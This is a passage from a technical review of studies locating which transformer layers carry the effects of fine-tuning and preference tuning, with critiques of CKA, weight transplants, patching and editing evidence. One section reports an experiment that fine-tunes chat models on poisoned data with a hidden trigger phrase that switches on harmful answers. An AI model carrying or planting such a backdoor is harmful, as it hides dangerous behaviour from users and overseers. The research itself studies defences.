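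To test their account, they multiplied the input vectors of seven toxic neurons in the tuned model by 10, and its toxicity score rose back to 0.458. This shows that the tuned model could still produce toxic text through these neurons. It doesn't show that DPO worked mainly by keeping their activations low, since amplifying toxic neurons could raise toxicity however DPO worked.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that part of the explanation directly, with Lee as a co-author. They set the 256 most toxic neurons of each untuned model to their average activations after DPO and measured how much of the reduction in toxicity this reproduced. They then did the same for all neurons whose contribution to an internal toxicity direction had fallen:

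| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | All neurons with a reduced toxic contribution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 117% |

(The last column is calculated from their toxicity scores.) The toxic neurons account for only a small part of the effect, so the original explanation was incomplete. The larger set reproduces most or all of the effect. Because it leaves out the neurons that DPO had made more toxic, results above 100% are unsurprising. It also contains 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons, so it does little to locate the behaviour.

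In all four models, the output vectors before and after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99, so the finding that small, distributed changes can have a large combined effect still stands. Yang and colleagues also found that the reduction in toxicity tended to grow towards the later layers. They caution that this may partly reflect their method, because they derived the toxicity direction from the final layer and used it to score all the others. The patched activations also combine changes inherited from earlier layers with changes made by the layer itself, so a large reduction in a late layer doesn't show that tuning that layer's weights produced it.

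## What studies found when they applied several measures to the same models

Of the studies below, only Zhao and colleagues' study of OLMo 2 combined weight norms, CKA and weight transplants, and it didn't apply all three to the same tuned model. The other studies compare a measure of change with a measure of importance, and their results differ on whether the layers that change most are the most important.

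### Three sets of tuned models in one study

Zhao and colleagues studied Mistral-7B and four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They compared activations and swapped layers between the released base and SFT checkpoints. For the weight profile, they did their own fine-tuning of the models on a separate dataset. They then trained another set with LoRA, applying it to a different part of the network each time.

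| Measurement | Tuned model | Result | Region it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight change | Their own fine-tune of OLMo 2 13B | Rises from about 0.05 to over 0.10 | Last layers |
| CKA | Released SFT version of OLMo 2 32B | Above 0.98 up to layer 56, then down to 0.94 | Last layers |
| Block swaps, scored on MMLU | Released SFT version of OLMo 2 13B | −0.001 for the first fifth, +0.003 for the middle, −0.002 for the last fifth | Middle |
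| Training one block, scored on GSM8K | New LoRA versions of OLMo 2 7B | 0.375, against 0.28 for all layers | Second fifth |

(MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems.)

The weight norm is raw and covers only attention, and the changes it measures are tiny. In OLMo 2 13B, a layer's four attention matrices hold about 105 million weights, so a norm of 0.10 means a typical weight changed by about 0.00001. Saving the model in bfloat16 would erase most changes that small. Released SFT checkpoints, however, usually differ from their base models in most of their stored weights. So this fine-tune probably changed the weights much less than the one that produced the released model, and its profile may not carry over to that model.

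As evidence that weights and activations are linked, Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of −0.79 between weight change and cosine similarity across the layers of OLMo 2 13B. But two measures that both change towards the output will correlate whatever the cause. Suppose weight change in a 40-layer model rises steadily from layer 21, while activation change stays at zero until layer 32 and then rises steadily. Their correlation is 0.81, although activations don't change at all in layers 21 to 32.

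They also used each layer's output to predict the next token directly. In the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MMLU stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers, then climbed above 60% within the last 14. They link this late rise to task adaptation. But *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that early layers predict worse than later ones even before fine-tuning, so the rise is at least partly due to how transformers prepare their output.

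### Swaps that barely moved the score

In the swapping experiment, Zhao and colleagues put blocks of SFT layers into the base model and blocks of base layers into the SFT model. The MMLU changes in the table come from hybrids with the base model's output head. If they tested 1,000 questions, as they did for their activation measurements, a gain of 0.003 is three more correct answers.

A swap can also turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. If this happened to a random 5% of answers, the score would typically vary by 0.007 on 1,000 questions and by 0.002 on the full test of about 14,000. None of the three MMLU changes is clearly larger than this variation.

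Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small but point out that the pattern was consistent across datasets and models. This consistency is better evidence than any single difference. They also tested the swaps on mathematics, programming, conversation and toxicity. But all tests of a given model use the same two checkpoints, so they aren't independent replications.

Interpreting the result also requires knowing how much SFT as a whole changed MMLU. If SFT raised MMLU by 0.004, a gain of 0.003 from the middle block would recover three quarters of the effect. If SFT lowered MMLU, the same gain would be in the opposite direction to the full effect. MMLU mainly tests knowledge, which instruction tuning may hardly change, so it is a weak test of where instruction following comes from.

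Zhao and colleagues suggest that swapping late layers hurts performance because those layers depend more on their neighbours. If so, the drop doesn't show that the late changes are unimportant. In Zhou's four-cell experiments, tuned late layers added much more when they received states from tuned early layers, and swapping only the late layers into a base model would hide most of that contribution.

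Zhao and colleagues say they compared base and SFT versions. However, their survey of open models lists OLMo-2-Instruct as a product of supervised fine-tuning alone, although the final Instruct version also went through DPO. If any of their comparisons used that version, the results also reflect preference tuning.

### Where training works best

For the LoRA experiment, they divided each network into five equal segments and trained only some of them, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. These are the GSM8K scores they report for the three larger models:

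| Model | Best choice of segments, counted from the input | Score | All layers | First fifth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Second | 0.375 | 0.28 | |
| OLMo 2 13B | Second to fourth | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Second and third | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last fifth gave 0.135, compared with 0.19 for all layers.

By Zhao and colleagues' notation, the best segment in the 7-billion-parameter model is in the lower half of the network, although they call it "upper-middle". They write it as 01000, where 10000 is the bottom of the network and 00001 is the top, so it is the second fifth from the input, or roughly layers 7 to 13 of 32.

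The 9.5-point gain in that model is about five times the sampling error if the evaluation used all 1,319 test questions. The 3-point gains in the larger models are less than twice the sampling error. These comparisons don't account for differences between training runs, and picking the best of several configurations overstates how well it would do in a new run.

With the same total number of trained parameters, training one segment gives each trained layer several times as many parameters as it would get if all layers were trained. This concentration could partly explain the advantage over training all layers. Comparisons between single segments avoid this problem, and interior segments still do better than those at the edges.

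In a finer test, they divided OLMo 2 13B into ten segments and measured accuracy on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about social groups. Accuracy was 0.450 after training the first segment, rose to 0.477 for the fifth, and fell to 0.382 for the last. Of their training tests, this one is the closest to alignment. But if the task was to decide whether each statement is toxic, guessing would score about 0.5, more than any segment did. The peak at the fifth segment may therefore show only that training there did the least harm.

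Zhao and colleagues also measured forgetting, using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on two sets of instruction prompts. On one set, the base model scored 14.53, a version trained in two middle segments 14.54, and a version trained in all layers 14.70. They conclude that middle layers take in new information without overwriting the old. A similar explanation to the earlier one is possible here, because a version that had simply changed less would also score close to the base model, and the comparison doesn't show how much each version had learned.

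Like any selective training, these experiments can only show where a skill can be installed, even if the advantage for the middle is real.

### Weight change and accuracy in a thousand training runs

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* describes a large experiment in which researchers fine-tuned 12 base models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten English datasets covering general instructions, programming, mathematics and older language tasks. Of 1,070 training runs, 1,059 finished. The researchers tested the resulting models on 12 benchmarks and mainly report on ten of the base models.

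At each depth, they correlated the size of the weight change with the overall gain in accuracy. The weight changes grew towards the output, but the correlation peaked at a relative depth of 0.6, or about layer 19 in a 32-layer model. They conclude that the largest weight changes are not the most consequential. At that depth, the correlation also held within each base model, so differences between model families don't fully explain it. The main text plots the coefficients but doesn't give their values.

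This kind of correlation can miss important layers because it depends on variation between runs. If every run changed the last layers by the same large amount, the size of the change would show no correlation with accuracy, even if the tuned model failed completely without those changes.

The training data could also explain why the correlation peaks in the middle layers. Alpaca and UltraChat, two sets of general instructions, usually improved performance, while the older language tasks hurt most benchmarks. If one kind of data both changes the middle layers more and raises benchmark scores more, the correlation would appear even if those layers don't cause the improvement. The training method could have the same effect if the analysis pooled LoRA and full fine-tuning. The full fine-tuning runs used a learning rate five times higher and smaller batches, so they probably changed the weights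 more.

Weight changes were also most alike across models in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning produces a shared mechanism for following instructions there. That would explain the similarity, though similar architectures and identical training data could also contribute.

They then estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of the activations, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how the texts are arranged. The base and tuned models hardly differed in the lower half of the network. From a depth of 0.6 to the output, the tuned models had a higher dimension. This difference begins where the correlation peaks. Since the residual stream carries changes forward, the depth where an activation difference begins may be a better clue to its source than the depth where it is largest.

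Zhao and colleagues found no such split. They measured *effective rank*, a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over directions, and it followed nearly the same pattern in the base and SFT models. The two studies used different models, texts and definitions of dimension, any of which could explain why their results differ.

Both studies found that the middle layers matter, but they differ on which ones. In a 32-layer model, the strongest correlation was around layer 19, whereas Zhao and colleagues got their best result on OLMo 2 7B by training layers 7 to 13. Their general recommendation covers 20% to 80% of the depth, which is most of the network. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, Chaudhury's patching results peaked at about half the depth. These results agree that the layers with the largest weight changes can be the wrong place to look, but they don't identify one common location.

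If researchers used weight change to decide which layers to patch, selecting the fifth of OLMo 2 13B's layers that changed most would pick only layers near the output and leave the middle untested. None of the studies here filtered layers this way and then patched the rest to check what the filter had missed. Sun and colleagues did check a filter on neurons and attention heads, but theirs multiplied each weight change by its gradient, so it already included the effect on the output.

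### Layers that changed and components the tuned model uses

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares representational change with causal importance more directly. The researchers fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for classifying sentiment, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French.

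Activation similarity (CKA) between each model before and after fine-tuning was lowest in roughly the last tenth of the layers, at about 0.7 to 0.9. Fine-tuning also shifted the attention heads' distributions over earlier tokens, but the layers with the largest shifts differed between models and tasks.

To measure importance, they applied edge attribution patching to the tuned model alone, using corrupted copies of the prompts with the decisive words masked. They kept the 400 highest-scoring connections and added up their scores in each layer.

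The scores were concentrated in a few layers, and many layers contributed almost nothing. The high-scoring layers were often not the ones where attention had changed most. The paper concludes that the amount of internal change correlates only weakly with causal importance, but it reports no coefficient in the main text or appendices.

The paper reports *normalized entropy*, which is 1 if a quantity is spread evenly over all layers and 0 if it is all in one. The importance scores had entropies between 0.40 and 0.74, lower than those of the attention changes. Importance is therefore more concentrated, but a difference in entropy doesn't rule out a strong correlation. For example, if the attention changes in four layers are 10, 11, 12 and 15 and the importance scores are 0, 1, 2 and 5, the entropies are 0.99 and 0.65, but the correlation is exactly 1. The paper's plots do show different layers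 at the top of the two rankings, but the strength of the relationship remains unknown.

The researchers checked the gradient estimates with real patches. Corrupting the selected connections lowered performance by 79% to 86% in the 12 combinations of model and task they tested. Corrupting 400 random connections lowered it by 44% to 67%. The selected connections were clearly important, but the random ones also caused a surprisingly large drop, given that even GPT-2 Small has more than 10,000 connections. A large drop alone therefore wouldn't show that a behaviour depends specifically on the selected part.

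The larger problem is that the ranking only describes how the tuned model does the task. Corrupting a word such as "tedious" in a review shows which components carry information about that word to the answer. The base model may have already used those components, and fine-tuning may have improved the result by changing something else. Running the same ranking on the base model, or patching between the two models on the same prompt, would test what fine-tuning added.

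In another experiment, researchers identified components that two tasks shared, froze them, and fine-tuned the rest of the network on one task. In all nine combinations, performance on the other task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Changes to the shared components may therefore cause some of the interference between tasks. But freezing any large set of components limits how far training can change a model, and the reported comparison did not include freezing a random set of the same size.

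The study supports distinguishing how much a layer changed from how important it is, but it can't show which layers carry alignment because none of its tasks tests refusal, tone or general instruction following.

### Restoring layers after training

Restoring trained layers to an earlier state predates these studies. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset individual layers of trained networks, mainly image classifiers, to their random initial weights. Resetting some layers caused little loss of accuracy, while resetting others was very damaging. They concluded that counting parameters or calculating norms is too coarse to describe what layers do. Their resets removed everything a layer had learned, whereas restoring the base version of a tuned layer removes only what post-training added.

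Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, used this kind of restoration to test a prediction from CKA. They fine-tuned five chat models on five datasets, then restored a few neighbouring layers at a time to their state before that fine-tuning. They counted a layer as critical if restoring the group around it raised test loss by a large amount.

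The CKA score compares each layer's activations with those of neighbouring layers in the model before fine-tuning. A low score means that the activations change sharply between those layers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they changed most sharply between layers 8 and 14 and changed little after layer 15.

Restoring these layers also tended to do the most damage. Across the five chat models, the rank correlation between the neighbour score and the loss after restoration ranged from −0.51 to −0.97, meaning that layers unlike their neighbours mattered more. The rankings of critical layers were fairly consistent across datasets, with average correlations between 0.61 and 0.87.

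This agreement is consistent with the late drop in CKA between base and tuned models, because a model can change its activations most in layer 10 and still differ most from its tuned version in layer 32.

Overlapping windows also make the correlations look more certain than they are. The 28 positions plotted for the 32-layer model are consistent with five-layer windows, in which case neighbouring windows would share four layers. Only about six such windows fit without overlapping, so the 28 points contain far less independent information than their number suggests.

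The result most relevant to post-training is that the same correlation did not hold in the pretrained Llama-2-7B, where it was between −0.31 and +0.15. Liu and colleagues include this model as a reference and see the contrast as a property of models that have already had some tuning. The method may therefore help predict how further fine-tuning will affect a chat model, but so far it doesn't predict which layers turn a base model into a chat model.

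They also tested the layers by training. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, they trained only the five layers with the lowest neighbour scores, and loss fell faster than when they trained the five with the highest scores. They then fine-tuned models on data with a hidden trigger phrase that switches on harmful answers, freezing five layers each time:

| Model | Nothing frozen | Five highest-scoring layers frozen | Five lowest-scoring layers frozen |
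|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

The figures are the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness rating. Freezing the layers that CKA picked weakened the attack most in every model. But freezing the supposedly unimportant layers also weakened it considerably, and Phi-3-mini still learned the behaviour fairly well with the CKA-picked layers frozen, so the attack can evidently use other parts of the network.

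A final experiment removed the few large directions that dominate CKA from Llama-2-7B-Chat. At layer 12, removing the largest principal component mostly changed the format of the answers. On one example question, removing the top three at that layer made the model assess every answer option, while the same removal at layers 6 and 20 left the final answer unchanged. So a similarity score that depends on a few directions may still reflect something the model uses, at least at layer 12.

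### Layers chosen by CKA for system prompts

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) used CKA and then patching on 17 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They kept the weights the same and changed the system prompt, the text placed before the user's message that tells a model how to behave. For 20 system prompts and 100 user queries, they compared each layer's activations with and without the system prompt.

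A layer counted as affected if CKA fell below 0.95. The share of affected layers ranged from 3.6% in the smallest Qwen model to 68.8% in OLMo 2 7B, and these layers usually formed continuous bands. On average across 14 of the models, prompts that assigned a persona affected 50% of the layers, while safety instructions affected 7%.

The researchers then replaced the activations of the five layers with the lowest CKA with those from the run without a system prompt. As a control, they did the same for the five layers with the highest CKA. On ten programming questions, they measured the share of lines in the answer that looked like program code. A model passed if patching the low-CKA layers changed this share by at least 0.01 more than patching the control layers did. Sixteen of the 17 models passed.

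That success rate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the control makes the test easy to pass. In layers with a CKA near 1, the replacement activations are often almost the same as the originals, so patching them can hardly change anything. The result shows that larger changes to the activations had larger effects. To show that CKA identifies the responsible layers, the control patches would have to change the activations by a similar amount.

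Usama and Chang argue that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply. The patching test can't confirm this because it measured code rather than refusals. CKA would also miss a safety instruction that works through a constant shift in activations.

They also derive a limit on how far small changes can lower CKA, and this limit grows with the square of the change. If the drop itself also grows with the square, a change three times as large lowers CKA nine times as much, which makes gradual changes across layers look abrupt. In OLMo 2 32B, CKA fell from 0.98 at layer 56 to 0.94 at the last layer, so its distance from a perfect score of 1 tripled. By this rule, the underlying change was only about 1.7 times as large at the last layer.

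### The results side by side

The table lists each measure separately, because the same study often points to more than one region.

| Study | Models compared | Measure | Layers indicated | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo 2 13B and their own fine-tune | Raw weight change | Last layers | Attention matrices only, not relative to the base weights |
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo 2 32B, base and SFT | CKA | After layer 56 of 64 | 1,000 averaged texts, which can inflate the scores |
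| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo 2 13B, base and SFT | Block swaps | Middle | MMLU changed by 0.003 at most |
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo 2 with LoRA in selected segments | Accuracy after training | Second to fourth fifths, depending on the model | Shows where training can work, not where released tuning acted |
| *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* | Ten base models and their fine-tuned versions | Raw weight change | Towards the output | Not relative to the base weights |
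| *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* | The same models | Correlation of weight change with accuracy gain | Relative depth of 0.6 | No intervention; data and training method could explain it |
| *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* | Four models before and after fine-tuning | CKA | Roughly the last tenth | Not alignment tasks |
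| *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* | The tuned models only | Edge attribution patching | A few layers, varying by model and task | Ranks what the tuned model uses, not what tuning changed |
| Liu and colleagues | Chat models before and after further fine-tuning | CKA between neighbouring layers, then restoration | Layers 8 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat | The prediction failed for the pretrained model |
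| Usama and Chang | One model with and without a system prompt | CKA, then activation patching | Bands that vary by model and prompt | No weight change; control patches changed little |

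## What evidence a claim about layers needs

To claim that certain layers carry a tuned behaviour, researchers need to show what the behaviour is, how much tuning changed it, what those layers contribute, and what the other layers do not contribute. Each part needs its own evidence, and researchers can collect most of it from two checkpoints and a set of prompts.

### Measuring the behaviour and the change

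A testable claim specifies the prompts, the chat template, the output measure and whether "where" means the layers whose weights changed most, whose activations differ most, or whose patching changes the output. "Putting tuned layers 12 to 16 into the base model makes it refuse harmful requests" is easier to test than "Alignment is in the middle layers" because it specifies a behaviour and a way to check whether those layers are sufficient to produce it. When claims are vaguer, researchers may think that correct results conflict when they answer different questions, or treat a large weight change as evidence that a layer computes refusal.

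A claim about layers should first report the total effect of tuning, because a share of a tiny effect means little. If tuning raises refusals from 88% to 90%, a hybrid that refuses 91% of requests recovers 150% of the effect, and one that refuses 87% recovers −50%. With 200 prompts, each of these rates has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so both shares could be noise.

A claim based on weight change needs at least a raw and a relative profile across layers, with attention and MLP matrices shown separately. If the normalization changes which layer ranks highest, the ranking partly reflects matrix size or the scale of the base weights. It is better still to weight the change by the inputs each matrix receives on the relevant prompts, since this links the measure to the behaviour.

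Researchers should debias similarity scores and compute them on both relevant and unrelated text. If a layer's activations change as much on web pages as on harmful requests, the change isn't specific to refusal. Researchers should also report the shift in average activations alongside CKA, because CKA ignores it.

Usama and Chang's study of system prompts shows why debiasing matters. They computed ordinary CKA over the tokens of one query at a time and counted a layer as affected if it scored below 0.95. With 30 tokens and 3,000 equally varied coordinates, unrelated noise would score 0.99. The inflation is smaller for real activations, but a layer could still change considerably and score above the threshold. As a noise baseline, they compared activations under identical prompts, which gave an average of 0.997 and a standard deviation of 0.003. The threshold is therefore about 16 standard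 deviations below the baseline, not 300 as the paper claims.

Patching in both directions guards against mistaking an essential part for a dispensable one, and researchers can compute the interaction from the same scores. Zhou recommends that any study attributing an effect of tuning to late layers test those layers on states from both models' earlier layers.

### Uncertainty over prompts and training runs

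Sampling many answers to the same prompt doesn't replace using more prompts. Loos and Eberle sampled 20 answers to each of 43 to 150 prompts per task and calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. In the extreme case, where a model always refuses half of 100 prompts and never refuses the rest, treating its 2,000 answers (20 per prompt) as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 percentage points for its refusal rate, when the correct figure is 5.

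Results also vary between training runs, since a new random seed may distribute the same behaviour differently over the layers. In Zhou's comparison of ordinary instructions and invented codes, the shift in interaction on Qwen was about three times as large in one run as in another. Resampling both runs and prompts gave an interval that almost exactly matched the range of the three runs. Three runs show that the effect varies a lot, but they are too few to estimate how far a fourth might fall outside that range.

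### Null comparisons

A null comparison measures what a researcher would see if the claim were false. Each of the following can defeat a claim about a set of layers:

| Comparison | What the researcher does | Result that defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Self-patch | Replaces a model's activations with its own | The output changes, so the patching code is faulty |
| Random layer sets | Transplants other sets with the same number of layers | Many of them have as large an effect |
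| Random weight changes | Adds noise to each base layer, with the same norm as the tuned change there | The noise produces the same activation profile, or moves the behaviour score as far |
| Unrelated tuning | Trains the base model on other data, such as code, with the same method and number of steps | The same layers from that model have a similar effect on the behaviour |
| Second training seed | Repeats the post-training with a different random seed | The effect moves to other layers |

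Retraining with a second random seed tests a claim about the training method. If the effect moves to different layers, a claim about the original checkpoint can still be true. Outside researchers usually can't repeat a company's post-training, so they have to limit the claim to the released model or study a model with published training data and code.

A fair test compares a block of neighbouring layers with other blocks of the same size. Five scattered layers can create ten joins between base and tuned layers, whereas a block in the middle creates two, so the scattered set may do worse only because it disrupts the network more. A 32-layer model has 28 possible blocks of five, few enough to test them all. The researcher also has to choose the block on one set of prompts and test it on another, because the best block ranks first by definition on the prompts used to choose it.

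A random weight change used as a control for fine-tuning should match more than the update's Frobenius norm, because at the same norm, noise stretches its inputs less than a typical fine-tuning update does. Randomly rotating the matrix of differences between the tuned and original weights solves this, since it keeps all the singular values and changes only the directions.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used a similar control for activations in a study of failures by AI agents. At the same layer, it replaced the direction linked to a behaviour with random directions of the same length, which changed the behaviour in at most 1 of 74 cases. This rules out the explanation that any change of that size would alter the behaviour. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost every direction the model uses. Unrelated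 tuning is a harder test because it changes the weights in directions learned through training.

### Predicting new interventions

The strongest test is to predict the result of an intervention that played no part in forming the claim. If layers 12 to 16 carry refusal, four things should happen on new prompts:

- Transplanting the tuned layers into the base model makes it refuse harmful requests.
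- Restoring the base layers in the tuned model stops it refusing them.
- Neither operation does much to the model's knowledge, fluency or answers to harmless requests.
- The same operations on other blocks have much smaller effects.

Researchers should write down the expected effect sizes before running the test. If removing the changes to these layers eliminates the aligned behavior, but installing them alone doesn't produce it, the test supports a weaker claim: the changes are necessary but also depend on changes elsewhere in the model.

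Checking other abilities is essential because a broken model can look like one that has lost only the target ability. When Loos and Eberle gave their fine-tuned models the base model's complete key-value store, semantic parsing largely disappeared, but 17% to 41% of the answers had collapsed into repetition loops. Counting only correct parses would not have shown whether the models had lost the parsing skill or the ability to write at all. Similarly, if a scorer counts every failure to comply as a refusal, a transplant that produces gibberish could appear to have transferred refusal.

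Researchers also need an intervention that they can't adapt to the location they are testing. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows why, using Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model with 1,024 attention heads. Wang and Veitch used classifiers to find the 16 heads whose activations best separated true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of these heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same to random heads worked much worse (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looked like good evidence that the 16 heads were special.

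They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The selected heads now did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but random sets of 16 were often just as good. Of 24 single heads they picked at random, five matched the full fine-tune, and none of those five had activations that separated true from false answers well.

A successful weight transplant is better evidence of which layers carry alignment than a successful trained edit, because the transplant inserts the change that post-training made and leaves the researcher nothing to optimize.

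### Does locating a behaviour help to change it?

Even a well-supported claim about which layers carry a behaviour may be a poor guide to which layers to change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with facts such as which country a city is in. It used *causal tracing*, which adds noise to the words naming the subject so that the model can no longer complete the sentence, then restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

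*Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared causal tracing results with the success of edits made using ROME, a method that replaces a fact with a false one by changing a single MLP matrix. ROME's developers had used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. But for 652 facts in GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default choice, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

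Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably came from the poorer result at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and aims, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

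They suggest that information builds up gradually in the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. Many layers could then store a given fact, although only some do. They conclude that tracing shows where the model's representations contain a fact as it processes a sentence, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer.

A claim about where the change learned in post-training acts can be true even if editing another layer could produce the same behaviour. Localization can therefore help explain the change, but it doesn't establish which layers are best to edit, which is a common reason for doing it. Anyone who recommends editing layers 12 to 16 because refusal is located there is making an additional claim, and has to test it by comparing edits to those layers with edits to others.

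Even when localization methods agree, their scores still need to be compared with editing success. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing, a gradient method and switching off MLPs gave closely matching results. But in one of the models, Dream, the rank correlation between the localization scores and editing success across layers was only 0.33, because editing worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing had identified.

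### The same question for unlearning

Unlearning means removing knowledge, such as private data, from a trained model. It should be a better case for localization than inserting false facts, because the model must already store the knowledge somewhere.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply to Hase and colleagues that the kind of localization matters. They argue that methods that trace effects on the output tend to select the components that turn a fact into an answer and miss the ones that retrieve it. For questions about which sport an athlete plays, they looked instead for the MLP layers where a classifier's accuracy at naming the sport from the activations rises rapidly. They then trained three models to name the wrong sport, changing the same number of weights for each localization method.

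To see whether the old knowledge was still there, the researchers retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the lost knowledge came back when output tracing had chosen the components to edit, compared with about 20% when the edits targeted the retrieval layers. Only one editing task showed this advantage, because relearning on the others was either too easy or too hard to distinguish the methods.

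Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (This is not the Lee who wrote the toxicity study.) They taught models facts about fictitious authors, then had them unlearn some of these facts by changing 10% of the output vectors of MLP neurons. A random 10% scored higher than the 10% chosen by any of three published localization methods, on a measure that combines forgetting with keeping other knowledge. In OLMo 2 7B, random selection scored 0.582 and the best method 0.542; in Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.529 and 0.525.

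Those methods might have identified the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues trained new facts into a random 10% of the vectors so that they knew where the knowledge was stored. They then unlearned the facts by changing either those vectors or a different 10%. Across two models and four unlearning methods, with five seeds each, they found no significant difference between the two choices (every p-value was above 0.3). Five seeds could miss a small advantage, but the measured gaps were slight. For one method on Llama, changing the correct vectors scored 0.593 and changing the others scored 0.586.

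*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) also planted knowledge in known places and found that targeting them helped. The researchers trained OLMo models on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups, and let each group's details change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then scored how well three existing unlearning methods distinguished the weights storing the details from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The best method scored 0.515 on email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model.

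A method restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915 and leaked the fewest deleted email addresses after further training designed to bring them back. But for numerical details such as phone numbers, the best ordinary method resisted equally well.

The two planting experiments are compatible, because Lee and colleagues scored models straight after unlearning, while Boglioni and colleagues also tried to revive the knowledge. Location may matter little for suppressing an answer but more for keeping it suppressed. But the restricted method also had a different training objective from the methods it beat, so location may not fully explain its advantage. Running the same objective on a random set of weights of equal size, as Lee and colleagues did, would separate the effect of location from the effect of the objective.

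Work on steering, which changes activations while the model runs, supports a similar conclusion. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined sign errors in mathematics. In all five models tested, the choice between plus and minus took place in identifiable late layers, along a single direction. Yet the same intervention at those layers worked 4% of the time in one model and 93% in another, partly because other components also wrote the sign or restored it after the intervention. The paper predicted this range before measuring it, which suggests that understanding more of the mechanism, including its backups, can guide intervention where knowing the location alone can't.

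Testing an intervention on a small scale may take less work than fully explaining the mechanism behind it. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to forecast the effects of interventions on individual items of knowledge. Localization results added little to the forecasts, but the response to a weak version of an intervention predicted the effects of stronger versions fairly well, with scores of 0.80 to 0.83 on new items (0.5 is chance). For weights, the equivalent would be to transplant a fraction of the change made by tuning before deciding which layers to study or edit.

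### Testing "refusal was added in layers 12 to 16"

Suppose a researcher patches the residual stream from a tuned 32-layer model into its base model and plots how much of the refusal behaviour each patch recovers. The curve reaches 0.15 after layer 11, climbs to 0.55 after layer 16 and then rises slowly to 1. The draft claim is that refusal was added in layers 12 to 16. (All the results in this example are invented.)

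The researcher collects 200 new harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, and uses the same chat template for the base and tuned models. The score is the logit of the first word of a refusal minus the logit of the first word of a compliant answer. The researcher also measures the share of full answers that are refusals, as a check on the score. The tuned model refuses 90% of the harmful requests, but the base model already refuses 10%, so it is slightly wrong to say that tuning "added" refusal.

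Raw weight change is largest in layers 28 to 32, and relative weight change is nearly the same across layers. Neither measure stands out in layers 12 to 16, but this doesn't refute the claim, since the late changes may serve other behaviours. Debiased CKA starts to fall at layer 13 on the mixed requests, but stays near 1 until layer 28 on web pages. So the activations begin to differ in the layers and on the prompts that the claim predicts, though this doesn't show that the difference causes refusal.

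Next, the researcher transplants the weights in both directions:

| Layers 12–16 | All other layers | Refusal score | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | −4 | 10% |
| Tuned | Base | −1 | 30% |
| Base | Tuned | +1 | 55% |
| Tuned | Tuned | +6 | 90% |

The total effect is 10. Inserting the five tuned layers into the base model gains 3 (30% of the total), and removing them from the tuned model loses 5 (50%). The interaction is +2, so these layers contribute more when the other layers are also tuned. Refusals of harmless requests and scores on a knowledge test hardly change in either hybrid.

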